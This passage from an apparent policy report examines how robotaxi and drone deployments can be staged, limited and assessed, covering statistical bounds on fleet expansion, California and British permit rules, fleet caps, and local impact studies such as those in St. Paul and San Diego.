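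The breadth of the question a company asks during a pause seems to matter. A company that asks how its cars should behave whenever they might be in a closed lane has a better chance of handling the next layout than one that asks only about the last set of cones. But a very broad question can keep a fleet parked indefinitely, as Austin's demand for a guarantee could have done.

These cases are too few to establish that any of these features causes success. The MAX had outside review, but its crashes had also killed 346 people, drawn worldwide attention and threatened to cost the manufacturer billions, any of which might explain why engineers worked so thoroughly. Even if outside review were the reason, one success in one attempt is consistent with any success rate above 5 percent. Four successes in four attempts would still be consistent with a rate as low as 47 percent.

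The known cases are also a skewed sample, because journalists write about pauses that follow crashes or end in another failure, while a company that stops its cars for a weekend, fixes a fault and restarts may never make the news. The success rate of short, voluntary pauses could therefore be much higher than one would guess from Waymo's freeway record. Companies could help settle this by reporting every safety pause to a regulator, along with the reason for it, the correction and the miles driven afterwards before any repeat.

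## Staged deployment

A company can limit the harm from an undiscovered fault by expanding deployment in steps and taking each step only if the evidence from the last one supports it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that developers can't be confident a driverless car is safe enough until they have run a large fleet, but can't justify a large fleet without that confidence. Small steps can avoid this problem, as long as the existing evidence is enough to justify each one.

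### What a staged plan contains

A staged deployment plan has to limit something. This is often the number of vehicles, but it can also be the area, the speed, the weather or how much the cars drive without a person on board. The best choice depends on the danger. A speed limit makes crashes less severe, while a limit on cars per neighbourhood does more to prevent traffic jams. A company that runs 100 cars in each of ten cities hasn't learned what 1,000 cars would do in one city.

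The plan should also state beforehand what evidence is needed to move to the next step. "Six months without a serious problem" is a weak condition, because a company could meet it by hardly driving. A minimum number of miles without one is better. For a known weakness, such as work zones, the company could count how many its vehicles have driven through.

The trigger for stepping back has to distinguish a warning from bad luck. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a rule that stopped such a fleet after any injury would stop it every 1.5 million miles on average. Over 10 million miles, the fleet would have about 7 injury crashes on average, and would have 12 or more by chance only about 4 percent of the time, so 12 would be a reasonable trigger. A single event should be enough if it is as alarming as a car driving off with a person underneath it.

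Finally, somebody has to decide whether the fleet has met the conditions. The company sees the data first, but it also profits from growth. In California, a regulator made Waymo go back to supervised testing on freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo will keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in each car.

### How large each step can be

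Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a serious failure, and that its failure rate is constant. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on that rate is 3 per 10 million miles. If the company wants to expect no more than one failure in the next step, even at that rate, the step can be s miles long, where:

s × 3 / 10,000,000 = 1

This gives about 3.3 million miles. If nothing goes wrong, the total is then 13.3 million, the bound falls to 2.25 per 10 million, and the next step can be 4.4 million miles. Each clean step adds a third to the total, so eight of them take the fleet to about 100 million miles:

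10 million × (4/3)^8 ≈ 100 million

A fleet with a true rate of 3 failures per 10 million miles would have a 10 percent chance of getting through the first two steps without a failure. If the company noticed the first failure at once and stopped, there would be one failure, but if it drove the remaining 90 million miles without stopping, it should expect 27 over those miles.

The company can choose a different level of risk, which changes the number of steps considerably.

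| Expected failures accepted per step, at the upper bound | Length of first step | Clean steps from 10 million to 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 million miles | About 70 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 million miles | About 15 |
| 1 | 3.3 million miles | About 8 |
| 3 | 10 million miles | 4 |

A fleet that starts at a million miles a month and grows by a third at each step needs about 27 months to complete the eight steps. If its cars were as safe as Waymo's and average human drivers covered the postponed miles, each million of those miles would mean about three more injury crashes, but a new company can't assume that its cars are that safe.

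The formula also works poorly after a failure. If one occurs at the end of the first step, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 3.6 per 10 million miles, and the same rule would let the fleet drive another 2.8 million miles. The plan therefore needs a separate rule requiring the company to investigate before the fleet drives any farther.

### Using what engineers knew before the road tests

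The rule of three leaves out everything engineers learned from simulation, design reviews and closed tracks. Bayesian statistics can include it, because an assessor states how confident they are before the road tests and then updates that confidence as the miles accumulate. But the usual method needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those numbers. Conservative Bayesian methods need only one or two statements from the assessor and then use the worst combination of probabilities consistent with them.

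Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to RAND's figure of 275 million miles. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10 percent belongs to cars only just worse than human drivers, because much worse cars would probably have killed someone already. The odds that the car is good enough start at 9 to 1. After n hundred million miles without a death, they become approximately:

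9 × e^(1.08n)

Reaching 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts only 10 percent confident, at odds of 1 to 9, needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure, so prior evidence reduces the miles needed only if it is strong.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, adapted the same approach to planning a fleet's growth. They begin with the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault. They then calculate how much further it can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. This amount, which they call the confidence horizon, is a multiple of the operation already completed.

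| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation with 95 percent confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times past operation |
| 72% | 0.5 times |
| 82% | Equal to past operation |
| 92% | 5 times |

At 92 percent, a fleet with 10 million clean miles could drive 50 million more, and it would pass 100 million in two steps instead of eight. Most of this faster expansion depends on the 92 percent figure, so the plan is only as reliable as the evidence for that figure.

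Adding vehicles uses up the horizon faster. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs 5 vehicles for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. Its horizon is five times that, or 600 vehicle-months, which would last ten years with the same 5 vehicles. If the company then adds 10 vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to about 10 months. Adding 3 a month for the first year and 10 a month after that keeps it above 15 months, which gives managers more time to notice a problem.

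Few engineers could be 92 percent confident that a robotaxi's software has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think that much confidence is plausible for something like a self-moving factory crane with a simple safety monitor that engineers can check thoroughly. For cars on public roads, they instead use confidence that the accident rate is very low, and they apply the method only to early testing. In their example, the assessor is 80 percent confident of such a rate and wants to be 90 percent confident that there will be no accident. One test car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. The fleet has then driven for 13 vehicle-months, and the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

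### What breaks the calculation

All these calculations assume that the next miles will resemble the last ones. That may not be true after a car moves to another city or gets new software. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many extra death-free miles a car would need after such a change if it had already driven 69 million.

| Confidence that the new city or software is no worse | Extra miles needed without a death |
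|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is, surprisingly, higher than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong prior confidence applied to the old city or software. The assessor has only a fairly weak belief that the new city or software is no worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studied a milder change, the same car moving from winter to summer driving in one city. Even with an assumed 90 percent confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. A company moving from Phoenix to a snowy city would have no good reason to assume that the new conditions were easier, so it should expect to reuse less of its evidence.

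Companies can also stage software updates by installing them on part of the fleet first. If 100 cars each drive 700 miles in a week, they will probably reveal a fault that occurs once every 10,000 miles, but not one that occurs once every 10 million. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk summary, argues that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, and that phased updates have the same problem. It proposes basing confidence on the safety case instead.

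A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) builds on a version in which engineers also record "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong. An engineer might write, for example, that the cars have never met a school bus with a broken stop arm. Recording defeaters suits staged deployment well, because each stage can test particular doubts. The talk's criticism is persuasive for a company that has little evidence besides miles driven without incident, but weaker for one whose prior confidence comes from a good safety case.

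Poor records can also distort safety assessments. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only "failure", an assessor can't tell which kind occurred, and even a calculation intended to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic.

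### Permit stages in California and Britain

California has the most detailed American rules for staged deployment. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must prepare a safety case.

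These distances are too short to show that crashes are rare. If a light vehicle completed 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on its injury crash rate would still be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in the places where Waymo operates. The mileage requirement can reveal a car that drives badly every day, but for rarer failures the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on what happens after deployment.

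The rules also let officials restrict or end a deployment. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, the DMV may revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard", and certain changes require a modified permit. The rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which gives the DMV flexibility but makes it hard for a company to know in advance what would lead it to lose its permit. Local emergency officials have a more limited power to order fleets out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the order, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

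Heavy lorries are now at the first stage. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies permitted to test them, and that the Teamsters union sued the DMV over the rules. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* notes that only 100,000 of the 500,000 test miles must be in California and that at least 26 states have less prescriptive rules. A company could therefore drive most of its test miles in Texas and may learn little from them about driving through California's mountain passes.

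Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, rather than to complete a set mileage. The government can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. Taxi-like services also need a permit, which requires the local licensing authority's consent, so cities have more say than in California. In 2025 the government announced that small commercial pilots without safety drivers could begin in spring 2026, before the full system takes effect in the second half of 2027.

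The British standard is demanding, but a pilot can test only part of it. If 100 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 3.7 million miles in a year, which would provide useful evidence about injuries but almost none about deaths.

### Caps on the number of cars

The fleet limit in American federal law concerns vehicle design, though many people mistake it for a safety test of self-driving software. Manufacturers normally certify their own vehicles as meeting federal design standards, some of which assume a human driver. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* explains that a company whose vehicle doesn't fully comply can ask for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Robotaxis with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, like those in Waymo's fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles, don't need an exemption.

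Amazon's Zoox, whose commercial service began in July 2026, has a temporary exemption. Tesla did not seek one for its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. It certified the car itself and began carrying passengers in Austin. NHTSA then opened an audit of up to 1,000 vehicles to examine the data behind that certification. The audit isn't a finding that Tesla broke the rules, and Protos puts the Cybercab fleet at only a few dozen. But if Tesla's certification is valid, the annual limit doesn't apply to the car.

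The limit is also loose. At 100 miles a day each, 2,500 cars would complete the earlier example's 3.3-million-mile step in 13 days. Another 2,500 could follow the next year, however few miles the fleet had driven.

The District of Columbia considered a much tighter cap. FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* describes a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis by 2028, with no more than 200 per company and 800 in total. A council committee rejected it in November 2026. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George, who voted against it, said the city "cannot be a guinea pig". Opponents also worried about jobs and how the cars would handle motorcades and protests. Supporters feared Maryland or Virginia would get ahead.

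The cap of 200 cars per company would have limited how many stopped if one company's software failed everywhere at once. A power cut could still affect all 800 cars allowed under the overall cap, but that is fewer than the roughly 1,000 Waymos in San Francisco during the city's blackout. The reported terms set no test for raising the caps, so the bill was only part of a plan for staged deployment.

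Lewis George's objection is serious, because the residents of a trial city bear risks that later cities avoid. Waiting would let Washington learn from other places, but few of them have as many motorcades. Waymo has tested in Washington with human drivers for more than two years. Before it considers another bill, the council could ask for the results, including how often drivers had to take over near motorcades and protests.

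### Michigan's proposed driving test

Most of these schemes rely heavily on the company's own evidence. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent tester examine how a car behaves before large-scale deployment. The researchers, mostly at the University of Michigan, designed two tests that don't require access to the car's software.

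The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test for people. The car has to deal with familiar situations, such as another vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. For a cut-in, the testers sort the cases by risk, based on how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash. They leave out cases that are trivial or physically impossible. A car that passes every sampled case gets a certificate for that skill, with a stated level of confidence. The testers also check how much room the car leaves, because braking too hard can cause a crash behind it.

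The certificate depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, over a wider range if the case is easy. The autopilots that Li and colleagues tested in simulation sometimes violated this assumption by failing an easier case after passing a harder one. Testers could check for such failures by adding some random easy cases, including trivial ones.

The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Its simulated drivers make human mistakes, such as failing to notice a neighbouring car, at rates that the researchers adjust to match real crash statistics. The software also makes dangerous moments more common and then corrects for this. If a dangerous cut-in happens in one of 10,000 real encounters but one of 10 simulated ones, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. A car that crashes 5 times in 1,000 simulated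 encounters therefore has an estimated rate of 5 crashes per million encounters. Without the adjustment, the testers would need about 200,000 encounters to see one crash.

The two tests would add an outside check that California's mileage thresholds don't provide. They would be most useful between supervised testing and the first large driverless fleet, and again after major software changes. But they examine one automated car among simulated human drivers, so they can't show what happens when hundreds of cars share the same fault.

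### Failures that appear only in a large fleet

The strongest reason to doubt staged deployment is that a small fleet may pass every step because it is small. In the earlier example of a power cut, 20 remote staff could keep only about 200 cars moving, however many the company owned.

| Cars in the fleet | Remote staff | Cars moving in the power cut | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | About 100 | Almost none |
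| 200 | 20 | Just under 200 | A few |
| 400 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 800 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 80 |

A company that grew from 100 cars to 200 would get almost no warning, but if it doubled again to 400, a power cut would stop half the fleet. It could look for the problem earlier by testing a small fleet with fewer staff, as in the last row. Two staff for 100 cars is the same ratio as 20 for 1,000, and the same proportion of the fleet stops. The company could run this test on a closed site, or with safety drivers who can move the cars, years before it owned 1,000 of them.

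The ratio of cars to staff is therefore worth limiting in its own right. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that a bill from state senator Dave Cortese would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor. A limit based on a normal day would be too loose, because requests to operators can rise sixfold in a power cut.

A simulated outage can test the staff without stopping any cars. The company could send them requests from 900 simulated vehicles alongside those from its 100 real ones, and measure how long they take to answer each request. Before each expansion, it could also repeat the lost-connection drill described earlier, using its real cars at a quiet hour with safety drivers on board.

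Drills can't reproduce all the effects of a large fleet. Simulated cars don't block real junctions, and 100 real cars are too few to overload a mobile phone network. The company can get closer to those conditions by concentrating its fleet, since 100 cars in one small neighbourhood may be as dense as 1,000 across a city. That would show whether the cars block each other in narrow streets, though residents would have to put up with any disruption.

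Drills also test only the failures that somebody has thought of. When other failures occur, smaller fleet increases are easier to reverse and make it easier to tell when the trouble began. A company that goes from 800 cars to 1,000 may still discover a new kind of jam, but it can return to a fleet size that worked by withdrawing 200 cars. If it goes straight from 200 to 1,000, it will have to withdraw 800, and it won't know whether the trouble began at 300 or at 900.

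## Impact assessment before deployment

In August 2024, driverless taxis kept waking people who lived beside a parking lot in San Francisco. Waymo's cars waited there between rides, and the company had programmed them to honk when another vehicle reversed too close. When the lot was crowded, they honked at each other from as early as 4 am. IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces* reports that Waymo had not anticipated how often the cars would honk in its own lots and updated the software to reduce the noise.

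The honking probably prevented some collisions, so it could have strengthened Waymo's safety case. Engineers writing a safety case have to show that the cars are acceptably safe, but they don't have to consider whether the noise keeps neighbours awake. An impact assessment is a study, done before a decision, of a system's likely effects on everyone, including people who never use it.

Some of those people appear in the cars' recordings. SlashGear's *Idling Waymo Robotaxis Catch The Attention Of Houston Police* reports that one Waymo model has 29 cameras. Waymo says police need a valid warrant to get recordings, but an assessor would also ask how long the company keeps the footage.

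A fleet of autonomous vehicles can help some disabled people and hinder others. It may let a blind passenger travel alone for the first time. But Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, reports that a Waymo car parked in a disabled space.

Bus passengers can lose time too. At San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes, and city shuttle buses got stuck in the same congestion. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of the cars.

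### The steps of an assessment

The table applies the usual steps to an invented city where a company wants to run 200 robotaxis.

| Step | What the analysts do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Choose the area, period and activities to study | The whole city for three years, including charging depots |
| Affected groups | List who could gain or lose | Riders, taxi drivers, bus passengers, cyclists, fire crews, people living near depots |
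| Baseline | Measure conditions before the service starts | Bus speeds, ambulance response times, drivers' earnings |
| Predicted effects | Estimate what will change, with a range | 4,000 robotaxi rides a day, half of them replacing rides with human drivers |
| Mitigation | Look for ways to reduce the harm | Depots away from homes, a charge on empty driving |
| Decision | Officials approve, refuse or set conditions | Approval for 100 cars at first |
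| Later check | Measure the same things again | A review after a year that can change the conditions |

If a driver completes 16 rides in a shift, the 2,000 daily rides that robotaxis take over amount to 125 shifts a day. This figure is more useful to a council than a general warning about jobs, because the council can compare it with the number of drivers who leave the trade each year anyway.

Nobody can measure the baseline once the service has started. After the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco told the state that its records could not fully show how stalled robotaxis had affected emergency response. The city could identify three events in which the robotaxis directly affected the fire department, but it had no full record of the delays.

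The baseline for traffic also depends on how passengers would have travelled otherwise. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a rider. At that rate, a car drives about 1.92 miles for every mile it carries someone.

| What the robotaxi ride replaces | Vehicle miles before, per mile of travel | Vehicle miles with a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
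| A drive in the passenger's own car | 1.0 | 1.92 |
| A ride-hailing trip, with 40 percent of miles empty | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| A walk or a trip on a bus that runs anyway | 0 | 1.92 |

If half of robotaxi rides replace ride-hailing, a quarter replace private cars and a quarter replace buses or walking, the passengers' travel produces about 77 percent more traffic than before. A fleet of 200 robotaxis providing 4,000 rides a day, averaging 4.25 miles each, would then add roughly 14,000 vehicle miles a day. In a city whose vehicles drive 6 million miles a day, that is an increase of about a quarter of one percent, which would hardly matter except where the robotaxis gathered. A fleet 20 times larger could add nearly 5 percent.

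### Looking for effects that nobody has listed

Analysts can estimate an effect only after somebody has thought of it. In *Taking Futures Seriously*, Ballard and Calo (2019) tried out methods for identifying more of the possible effects, using delivery robots and drones as their example.

They began with a short story set in 2037, in which a woman has left a portfolio at home and orders a robot to fetch it. The portfolio is too heavy to deliver by air, so one robot carries it across the water and hands it to another on land. Robots on the pavement show her embarrassing advertisements based on her searches. They took three themes from the story to develop: delivery by water, personalised advertising and customers' choice of robot.

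Scenario planning turns such themes into several contrasting futures so that decision-makers can work out how they would respond to each. Ballard and Calo drew a diagram of branching decisions and sketched five scenarios. In one, advertisements make delivery cheap but distract people and invade their privacy. In another, cities ban the advertisements, which makes delivery more expensive for poor households and leads to lawsuits over free speech. The other three involve ships that release thousands of drones, families that keep drones almost like pets, and robots that travel underwater or along subway lines.

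Ballard and Calo then used a futures wheel. Participants write one trend in the centre of a page, put its direct effects in a ring around it, and add further rings for the effects of those effects. Ballard and Calo started with advertisements on every delivery robot and arrived at "no drone zones" and a possible increase in inequality between neighbourhoods. They reached the second result from three different direct effects.

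Finding several routes to one effect matters because a long chain of events is unlikely to be completed. If each of four links has a 50 percent chance of happening, the whole chain has about a 6 percent chance. But if an effect can come about in three independent ways, each with a 20 percent chance, it has a 49 percent chance of happening. People rarely know these probabilities, so an effect on the outer rings is better treated as something to monitor than as a reason to refuse a permit.

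The exercise took only hours and showed gaps in existing law. For instance, American states had written their rules for small carts on pavements, which left no legal way to operate a delivery robot that travelled by water. But Ballard and Calo warn that participants can identify only effects within their own frames of reference. None of their five scenarios includes a drone hitting a crane or a cable, as Amazon drones later did. A crane operator and a cable installer in the group might have pointed out these risks.

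### From parking fees to traffic jams

The roboticist Rodney Brooks once drove up and down a street near a shop, waiting for a parking space, and realised that a self-driving car could have circled while he was inside. In *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, Millard-Ball (2019) traced the direct and indirect effects of this idea, using data on 86,453 daily car trips to downtown San Francisco.

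1. An owner avoids the parking fee by letting the car drive around empty. Paid parking averaged $2.94 an hour, while an electric car circling at 2 km/h would cost about $0.48.
2. Driving slowly costs less per hour, so the cars choose congested streets and slow each other down. In a simulation, fewer than 4,000 cars brought their own speed below 2 km/h.
3. Cheap waiting encourages more people to drive downtown.
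4. Parking fees no longer limit traffic, and the city loses one of its main ways of controlling congestion.

Millard-Ball estimated the third effect from earlier research on how drivers respond to parking prices. With an elasticity of −0.3, a fall in the average cost per trip from $4.66 to $0.48 changes the number of trips by a factor of:

(0.48 / 4.66)^(−0.3) ≈ 1.98

The number of trips would almost double. With empty driving included, vehicle travel would increase by 106 percent, or by 65 to 145 percent for other plausible elasticities. Buses stuck behind the circling cars would lose passengers, some of whom would start driving, but the model leaves out this further effect.

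Millard-Ball calls the results an illustration, not a prediction, and assumes that most of the cars are privately owned. *Estimating savings in parking demand using shared vehicles for home-work commuting* (2017) gives a more optimistic estimate, in which shared self-driving cars could halve the parking spaces commuters need while adding only about 2 percent to the distance driven. The estimates differ so much largely because one is for mostly private cars and the other is for shared cars, and Millard-Ball also counts the new trips that cheap parking would attract.

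*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed 86 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025. About 54 percent of those miles had a passenger on board. The empty share had settled at 43 to 45 percent by the end of that period, which is not much worse than conventional ride-hailing, where an earlier estimate put it above 40 percent.

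Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the miles Waymo drove with no ride assigned grew by 50 percent in one quarter, while the number of rides fell by 3 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas, but the data do not show the cause.

Empty driving is therefore common, but nobody has shown that robotaxis do it to avoid parking fees. Waymo says its cars park in public spaces between trips to avoid congesting the streets. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026) supports this, reporting complaints about cars parked in the Westchester district at all hours. Austin had fined the company for 64 tow-away-zone violations by July 2026. Millard-Ball's model included free street parking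 as a way to avoid fees, and that part of the forecast looks more accurate than the part about deliberate circling.

In one case that did look like circling, an Atlanta resident counted about 50 empty Waymos entering a cul-de-sac between 6 and 7 one morning, according to WSB-TV's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*. Waymo said it had fixed the routing, which suggests the cause was a software error rather than an attempt to save money.

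Private owners might behave differently from a taxi company. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave 43 households in the Sacramento area a chauffeur for a week or two to imitate a self-driving car. The households' vehicle miles rose by 60 percent, and more than half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car. Their public transport trips fell by 70 percent. The households may have saved up errands for the chauffeur, which would exaggerate the effect. Travel grew most among households with mobility barriers, so discouraging the extra miles across the board would also take away some of the main benefit.

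A charge for circling could reduce it without anyone having to prove why a car is empty. Millard-Ball calculates that if parking costs $4 an hour and circling costs $0.48, a circling fee of $3.52 an hour would make the two cost the same.

### St. Paul and San Diego

On 14 October 2026, the city council of St. Paul, Minnesota, voted 7 to 0 to order a study before robotaxi companies start commercial service there. Minneapolis, across the river, had just tried to require a person in every robotaxi. St. Paul's planning commission must examine issues including jobs, emergency response, disability access, parking, public transport, data storage and the city's power to regulate, according to the trade magazine Mass Transit. CBS News' *St. Paul City Council approves plan to study impact of robotaxis* adds winter weather, which Waymo's safety figures hardly cover.

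The list covers nearly everything an impact assessment should, and the city can still measure its baseline. But the resolution has no deadline. Council president Rebecca Noecker expects the study to take six months to a year, and the reported terms don't stop a company from launching in the meantime.

In January 2026, San Diego's transit board voted 12 to 1 to oppose Waymo's expansion without local oversight (KPBS, *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego*, 2026), but the state controls the service. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) received protests from the transit system and its taxi committee, along with 29 supportive responses, and approved the expansion in August. Its staff had earlier asked Waymo for more information about unaccompanied children and passengers' safety during disruptions.

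The San Diego city council's resolution of 14 September asked the state to restore local control. It also called on companies to reduce empty driving, protect residents' data and keep charging hubs away from homes and schools, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026). These are sensible mitigations, but according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026), California cities cannot approve, deny or tailor robotaxi operations.

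Even the state's powers are narrow. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the DMV must approve a company's application if the cars are safe and the company has met the department's rules. The DMV probably could not refuse an application because a study found heavy job losses.

### SORA and the EU AI Act

Many drone operators in Europe have to complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. The operator scores the danger to people on the ground, based mainly on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower this score. The operator also scores the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two scores together place the flight in one of six levels, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the drone, the crew and the procedures.

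SORA has a clear advantage over a general study because each score leads to specific requirements. But it is closer to a safety case than an impact assessment. It leaves out privacy, and a low score is not evidence that people will tolerate the noise of 200 flights a day over their gardens.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the authorities of the results, but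 do not need their approval.

The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment described in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk duties. This one now applies from 2 December 2027.

Article 27's assessment requirement will not cover most of the machines discussed here. The Act leaves the driving software of cars and the flight software of civil aircraft, including drones, mainly to separate vehicle and aviation laws. It also exempts AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic from Article 27, and it excludes military systems altogether. A police force that put face recognition on a drone could still have to assess the face recognition, but not the flight software.

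### Paperwork, protectionism and poor forecasts

Assessments can take years, and officials can ignore the findings. In 2020, the White House Council on Environmental Quality reported that federal agencies had taken an average of four and a half years to complete an environmental impact statement. A robotaxi company could replace its software many times in that period. A city can limit delays by setting a deadline, and can make findings harder to ignore by deciding beforehand which ones would lead to which conditions, as SORA does.

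Some critics suspect that officials want to protect existing drivers. In Mass Transit's *CA*, the economist Norm Miller argues that protecting them is the only reason to ban robotaxis from San Diego's airport. The suspicion is reasonable, since the transit board's taxi committee helped lead the opposition. In St. Paul, one council member contrasted drivers with "billionaire taxi CEO's" before the study began.

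Job losses are still a real effect, and about 10,000 people in Minnesota drive for ride-hailing services. An honest assessment would count those losses as job losses, alongside benefits such as lower fares or safer rides, instead of presenting them as a safety problem. It would also apply the same questions to every company. If a council charges robotaxis for empty miles but exempts human drivers, who also drive many empty miles, it is probably protecting someone. The economist James Hamilton proposes letting robotaxis use dedicated stations at the airport for a higher fee, which would address congestion without a ban.

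One objection to early assessment is that people know too little about a technology at that stage, which is one half of Collingridge's dilemma. Early rules have gone wrong. Ballard and Calo recall that Nevada had to rewrite its first driverless car law after a year because it accidentally covered ordinary features such as automatic parking.

Forecasts in older fields have a mixed record too. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared predicted and actual traffic for 210 transport projects. Rail forecasts were on average 106 percent too high, and half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent. Buckley (1991) checked environmental predictions in Australia and found that they were 44 percent accurate on average, and less accurate where the damage was worse than expected.

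Forecasts about robotaxis are unlikely to be more accurate than forecasts about railways, with which transport planners had long experience. A council should not base a permanent decision on a single forecast. It can approve a service for two years, publish the predictions and require a new decision when the permit expires. Ballard and Calo recommend such expiry dates for laws, and found only one state that had included one in its rules for delivery robots.

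St. Paul also has much better evidence than a city would have had in 2019. It can use California's figures on empty miles and San Francisco's experience of blackouts, and focus its own work on local questions, such as where 200 cars would wait during a snow emergency, when ploughs need the kerbs clear.
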